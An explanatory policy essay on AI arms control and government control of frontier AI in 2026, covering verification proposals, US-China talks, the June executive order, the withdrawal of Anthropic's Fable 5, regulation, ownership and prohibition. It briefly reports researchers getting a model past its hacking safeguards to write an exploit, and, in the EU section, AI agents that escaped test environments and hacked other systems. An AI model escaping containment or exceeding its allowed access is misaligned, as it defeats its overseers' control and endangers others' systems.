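**An inspectorate like the IAEA** is the most common proposal. Ansari summarises a version by the researcher Haydn Belfield, which combines an International AI Agency with national rules based on computing power. A neutral agency would help smaller countries, which have no spy satellites of their own. But the IAEA mostly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would have to inspect the two leading powers. The American and Soviet missile treaties, under which each side sent its own inspectors, may therefore be a better model. Scher and colleagues lean towards this approach. Their proposed treaty has a technical body, but the United States and China would be the first members of its governing council and could each do their own checking.

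**A non-proliferation bargain** would offer other countries something in return for restraint. In the "Chips for Peace" plan that Hatz describes, members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and deny chips to countries that refused to join. Deciding what to share is difficult. A country that receives chips could use them for banned training. Remote access to a model is safer because the provider can cut it off, but that also makes it a less attractive offer. Hatz also reports the objection that a club of rich countries would deepen global inequality, a complaint many governments already make about the nuclear treaty.

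**International ownership** would follow the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which Hatz says Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived for AI. An international body would do the most dangerous work, and any large private or national project would be a violation. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable even today, by which they mean that the partners can see how a joint project spends its resources. Running a joint laboratory would not prove that nobody has a secret one, so its members would still need to track chips. They would also have to persuade governments and investors to hand over one of the world's most valuable industries, which seems very unlikely without a severe crisis.

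**Deterrence by sabotage** needs no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of mutual assured destruction "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). Each country would hold back for fear that rivals would sabotage its AI project.

The main attraction of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it relies on self-interest rather than trust. But it requires a government to strike first, on uncertain evidence of how close a rival is to success, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that nobody could miss. The government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and the victim might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. Large data centres are easy targets, but sites with 5,000 chips are not, and a model would survive if someone had copied its weights elsewhere.

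Iran's recent history is also discouraging, because inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium after the bombing. Attacks on data centres could likewise push AI projects into hiding, making them harder to attack or inspect later.

Sabotage and treaties overlap somewhat, since Scher and colleagues also allow for disruption as a last resort. An agreed procedure would at least give the accused country a chance to disprove the suspicion. All of these designs depend on the ability to find a large hidden project, so better detection would help whichever one governments chose.

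### Where diplomacy stands

The historian Ferguson, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June 2026, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Ferguson argued for a quick move to détente and compared the situation to the nuclear rivalry around the time of the Cuban missile crisis.

After a summit in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary,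 Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

A promise about military decisions is the kind of rule on behaviour that Vaynman and Volpe recommend, and it goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. It is also very hard to check, because an officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets a day is at least formally involved in every decision.

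The incident channel may prove more useful. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

Wider efforts have produced less. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That is very short for arms control, since the chemical weapons treaty took two decades to negotiate.

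Two weeks before Guterres spoke, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Even a strict text would not have covered most advanced training, because the two countries that lead in AI had not signed.

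Public accounts of these efforts mention no limit on training, no register of chips and no inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest working towards a full treaty in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building, and Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. A register of new chips would be a sensible early stage. Neither country would have to stop training AI models, and the longer they wait to set up the register, the more unregistered chips inspectors would later have to find.

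## How far do governments direct AI development, and should they own it?

A government can control the AI companies on its own territory without a treaty. At the start of 2026, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, had no federal law on advanced AI and a president who opposed regulating it. By July, the government had forced one company to switch off its best models and persuaded another to delay a release.

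### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is mostly about defending computer systems. One part of it, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the government can see powerful models early:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
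2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to any other trusted partner.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Taking part is voluntary. The order even specifies that this part of it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

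A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

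On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government used export controls, which cover foreigners inside the United States as well as shipments abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

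The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the order took almost nothing away from attackers. One of the tested models, Kimi K2.7, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which usually publishes its models' weights, so an American order could not have withdrawn it.

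Most of this evidence comes from the company whose product was stopped. Officials who had just heard of a possible flaw in a model with a huge number of users had a decent reason to stop it first and investigate later. The pause led to a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. But the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and 18 days is a long time to spend finding out that much weaker models could do the same thing.

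Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and were not seriously frightened of the model. Nobody outside the government can easily test this, because Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

### Is this a licensing system?

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to vetted partners (also reported in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The administration approved a general release about 12 days later.

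In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the administration decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He makes the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already reached much the same conclusion in June.

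The label is fair, but a proper licensing law would tell a company what it has to show, how long a decision may take and where to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. If officials hold back a model, its developer cannot prove that the model met an unpublished standard.

Conner worries that an administration could abuse its power over AI models. It could secretly give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to a model before an election, or delay one company's release to help a competitor. These examples are hypothetical, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

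A licensing law might still be hard to defend in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. The encryption controls of the 1990s met a similar free-speech objection. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

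So far the US government can stop an AI company's release, but it does not choose what companies train, and it does not pay for most of the work.

### State, European and Chinese law

Some American states have passed AI laws that Congress has not. The details on New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European details come from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

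| Law | In force | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar rules, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers |
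| China, generative AI measures | August 2023 | Security assessment and registration before many public launches |

The state laws mostly require disclosure. They may not last in their present form, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Their penalties are also much smaller than the European ones. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million in Europe and $1 million for a first violation in New York, where bad publicity would hurt the company more than the fine.

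The Commission may soon test its powers. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission has much less power over a model before its release, even when the model is already causing trouble.

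China has the most explicit permission system, although it calls this registration. Before offering the Chinese public a chatbot able to influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test a model with at least 2,000 questions and check that it refuses at least 95 percent of those it should refuse. Much of this concerns political content. Research and internal use are exempt.

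The Chinese government also directs companies through money and informal pressure. Besides the state investment funds, it holds small "golden shares" in subsidiaries of some internet companies, which can come with a board seat. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, so that they would use domestic ones. This comes much closer to directing industry than anything in the American order. But private companies build most of China's leading models and publish many of their weights, and the government cannot recall published copies either.

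### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Rules on releasing AI models would not have covered the year's most sensitive AI results, because these came from models that only their developers could use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

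Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two companies named no algorithms and will not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged a faster switch to those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years early. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that a general collapse of encryption is not imminent.

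No American law makes mathematics "born secret", as nuclear data are. The government came closest in 1978, when it put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor. It withdrew the order after protests. In 1981 a group of academics recommended that researchers voluntarily show cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them.

The December arrangement resembles that voluntary review, or Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet, which failed when others published. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third could well do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. But the companies need to keep the weaknesses secret only until most systems have switched, whereas a bomb design stays useful indefinitely. Even after the switch, though, a spy who recorded encrypted messages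 years ago could still read them.

The government has a conflict of interest rather like the old Atomic Energy Commission's. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could gain from a weakness that stayed unfixed. In this case the NSA warned the public, which counts in its favour. The companies and the government seem to have behaved responsibly, but the June order did not require either company to report what it had found.

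### Rules for private companies

Governments could go further with anything from a proper licensing law to an outright ban. A good policy would prevent disasters without giving anyone too much power, starting a race with other countries or losing most of the benefits of AI. These aims conflict, and the proposals differ mainly in which aims they sacrifice.

The heads of the three leading American developers want outside checks on the most capable models, according to Axios. Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The agency would have the power to block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory. Altman proposes an American-led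 forum, loosely modelled on the IAEA, that would certify countries and companies and reward compliance with access to advanced models.

Amodei's version is the strongest for safety because an agency could block a model before its public release. None of the three would do much about Chinese open-weight models, and a check at release would miss models that a company uses only internally. A law could cover those internal models by requiring developers to report dangerous abilities during training. The cryptographic findings are a good argument for such a rule.

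In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026), a national security journalist, objects to the threshold in a draft bill that Anthropic supports. The bill would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Ackerman treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, since California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, and ordinary liability and criminal law still apply to smaller harms. But he is right to be suspicious when a company helps to write the test for its own products.

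Licensing can also protect the companies that already have licences. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that new rules would require. Governments can address this by limiting the rules to very large developers, as New York has done. This spares most start-ups but misses a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that release limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese competitors a victory. The effect depends on whether the delays accumulate. If reviewers held every new model for 30 days, customers would always get the best model a month late, but the lag would not grow, because the developer could train the next model while officials tested the last one. A month matters when Chinese models are only a few months behind, but it would not give away the technical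 lead, which depends on what developers have built and not on what they have released. Unpredictable restrictions could do more damage, since foreign customers who lost Fable 5 overnight may want a supplier that Washington cannot cut off.

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, objects that any federal checkpoint for models will become a political tool for whoever is in office. The secrecy since June supports his argument. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger considerably, though probably not remove it.

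### A public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Adam Thierer opposes the proposal in an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He also cites reports that senior Trump officials have held preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about taking shares or part of their profits.

The US government now holds stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). The first was in the chipmaker Intel, in August 2025. The government took 9.9 percent for $8.9 billion, much of which it had already promised Intel as grants.

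The main argument for a public stake in AI companies is that it would spread the profits more widely. If AI replaces a large share of human work, profits could go to a few shareholders while revenue from wage taxes shrinks. A government that owned half the shares could pay half the dividends out to the public. Buying those shares would be expensive. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, half of that company alone would have cost $250 billion, or about seven times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. If the government took the shares without paying, investors would treat the policy as a very large tax and invest less in future companies.

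Owning shares in a company does not necessarily give a government control over safety. The U.S. government agreed to vote its Intel shares with the company's board on most matters, so owning a tenth of the company gave it little formal power. At U.S. Steel it holds a single golden share with special rights, and Thierer reports that it used this share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government could therefore get a veto over dangerous AI models without owning half of the company that builds them.

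Ownership might make the government a worse regulator. A treasury that depended on AI dividends would lose money whenever officials delayed a model's release. Norway has partly avoided this problem with its oil fund, which owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and mostly leaves companies to run themselves. But the fund holds small stakes in thousands of firms, and a government that owned half of OpenAI would find its stake much harder to ignore.

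### A state-run project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). It proposed giving the leading AI, cloud and data centre firms long-term government contracts and funding rather than replacing them, much as the wartime Army had used DuPont and Union Carbide.

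A state project could do some things that competing companies find hard. It could keep its weights under military security and take as long as it needed to test its models, because no quarterly results would depend on the launch. It could also share safety findings among teams that now keep them from one another. It would have these advantages only if the government were in less of a hurry than the companies, but the commission's stated aim was to race.

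In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Daniel Poneman, deputy secretary of energy under President Obama, doubts that the government could monopolise AI as it did fission, because private companies already have the people, the inventions and the money. He still wants the department to be more involved in AI. Matching what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were investing in 2026 would take most of the US defence budget.

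The original Manhattan Project is also a warning about racing. American leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) points out that Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after his advisers told him it would take three or four years. The Americans were therefore racing a competitor who had dropped out, and their success helped start a real race with the Soviet Union. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, adds that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists who objected.

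The parallel is imperfect, since China has an advanced AI industry. But nobody can be sure how hard its government is racing towards superintelligence rather than spreading useful AI through its economy. An openly announced American crash programme could easily persuade Beijing that it needs one too. Competing companies also provoke rival states, though a government can more plausibly deny that the companies' products are weapons.

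### Full nationalisation

Ackerman wants the government to take full ownership of the AI companies without compensating their owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and sees the issue as one of sovereignty. His best evidence comes from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, and Jacob Coxon resigned from the company because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Ackerman suspects that some such forecasts are sales talk, but argues that the public can't tell which ones. If private companies gave similar warnings about a nuclear reactor, no government would let them run it on their own terms.

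His legal route, the Defense Production Act of 1950, is weak. The Act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and direct scarce materials. It once also let the government requisition property if it paid compensation, but that power lapsed in 1953. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled he had no authority to do so. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay for what it took.

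The objection about power seems more serious. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. A president can give the order from anywhere on Earth, and it could kill millions of people. A chief executive who releases a model causes harm only later, through the people who misuse it, but Gibbons thinks that in both cases too much depends on one person. Many Americans also dislike the nuclear arrangement, and some members of Congress want to require more than one person to approve a first strike.

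The comparison is a good argument against leaving releases to Altman or Amodei alone, but a poor one for nationalisation, which would put advanced AI under the same president who already controls the nuclear arsenal. Competitors, investors and boards constrain company heads, and companies can reverse most releases unless they have published the weights. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he was back within days, so these checks are not very strong. But Anthropic could at least refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which a nationalised Anthropic would have had no standing to do.

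Ackerman complains that the industry is embedding itself in the security services, but nationalisation by the federal government might complete that process. He could answer, correctly, that voters can remove a president but not Altman. Congress could also put the companies under an independent public body, somewhat like a central bank, but a president who wanted the country's most powerful technology would have strong reason to attack that independence.

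Nationalisation could make AI safer by removing the pressure to release models for profit and by letting one owner halt all American work at once. A licensing agency with authority over training could also order that halt. The government would acquire the buildings and the weights but could not keep the staff, many of whom could find work abroad. Officials took Fable 5 off the market in an evening without owning any of Anthropic, so ownership seems to add fairly little control.

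### Thierer's case against state ownership

Thierer objects to every form of public ownership, from a full takeover to a minority stake. He makes four arguments.

**Innovation.** Letting many firms try and fail shows which ideas work, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. Officials would have to pick the winners, and would probably favour established firms. This argument is persuasive for a technology with thousands of uses, but less so for the few most capable models, which only a handful of firms can afford to build. The internet, his main example of success, also began as a Pentagon research network.

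**Cronyism.** Companies under political control work to please politicians. Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board that regulated American airlines and concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that Congress should abolish it, which Congress did. The example is strong, but the board regulated private airlines and owned none, so it is equally an argument against badly designed licensing.

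One argument against centralised control is that the United States leads in technology because of private investment and openness to new ideas, and would lose that advantage by copying its rivals' centralised methods. The size of private spending on AI supports this argument, but China's success with a mixed system suggests that heavy state involvement does not have to prevent success.

**Speech.** People increasingly get information from AI, so a government that owned the models could control their answers. Thierer points to Brendan Carr, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The risk to speech is his best argument, because owning the main chatbots would give a state considerable influence over what people read, which building bombs does not. Governments can also make demands about models' answers without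 owning them, as China does with its refusal tests.

Thierer would rely on taxes and rules that apply to every industry. These could deal with inequality and ordinary harms, but they would be too slow for a model that could cause a catastrophe in its first week. He says little about that case.

### Prohibition

Sanders also wants to ban some kinds of AI. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Newsweek reported that in early December Sanders called AI a national emergency and again urged a pause and a ban.

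If superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents fear, prohibition has the strongest safety case, because it is the only option that does not rely on someone using the technology wisely. It would also keep both companies and presidents from gaining the power of superintelligence. It applies Joy's idea of relinquishment only to superintelligence, so much of ordinary AI could in principle continue.

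The word "precursor" broadens the goal. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. Such a bill is hard to draft because a ban that waits for superintelligence comes too late, but one that starts much earlier has to cover useful products. In November Casar prioritized a ban on AI that builds better AI. This is a clearer target, but inspectors would have to decide when AI's help with research becomes self-improvement.

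A ban in one country would also leave other countries free to continue the race. The United States could give up biological weapons alone because it still had nuclear ones. If it gave up advanced AI alone, it could lose both military strength and a large industry. Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable, so stopping first is sensible even if no other country follows. That is right if the danger is close to certain. If it is less likely, a government would probably want China to stop too, and so would need an agreement with working verification.

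In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case it ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. A few days earlier, Rasser (2026) had used the 18-day withdrawal to argue for measures between inaction and a shutdown, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

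Such tools would be useful under almost any of these policies. They would also have to cover more than the June order, under which Anthropic could keep training new models during the 18 days when the public could not use Fable 5.
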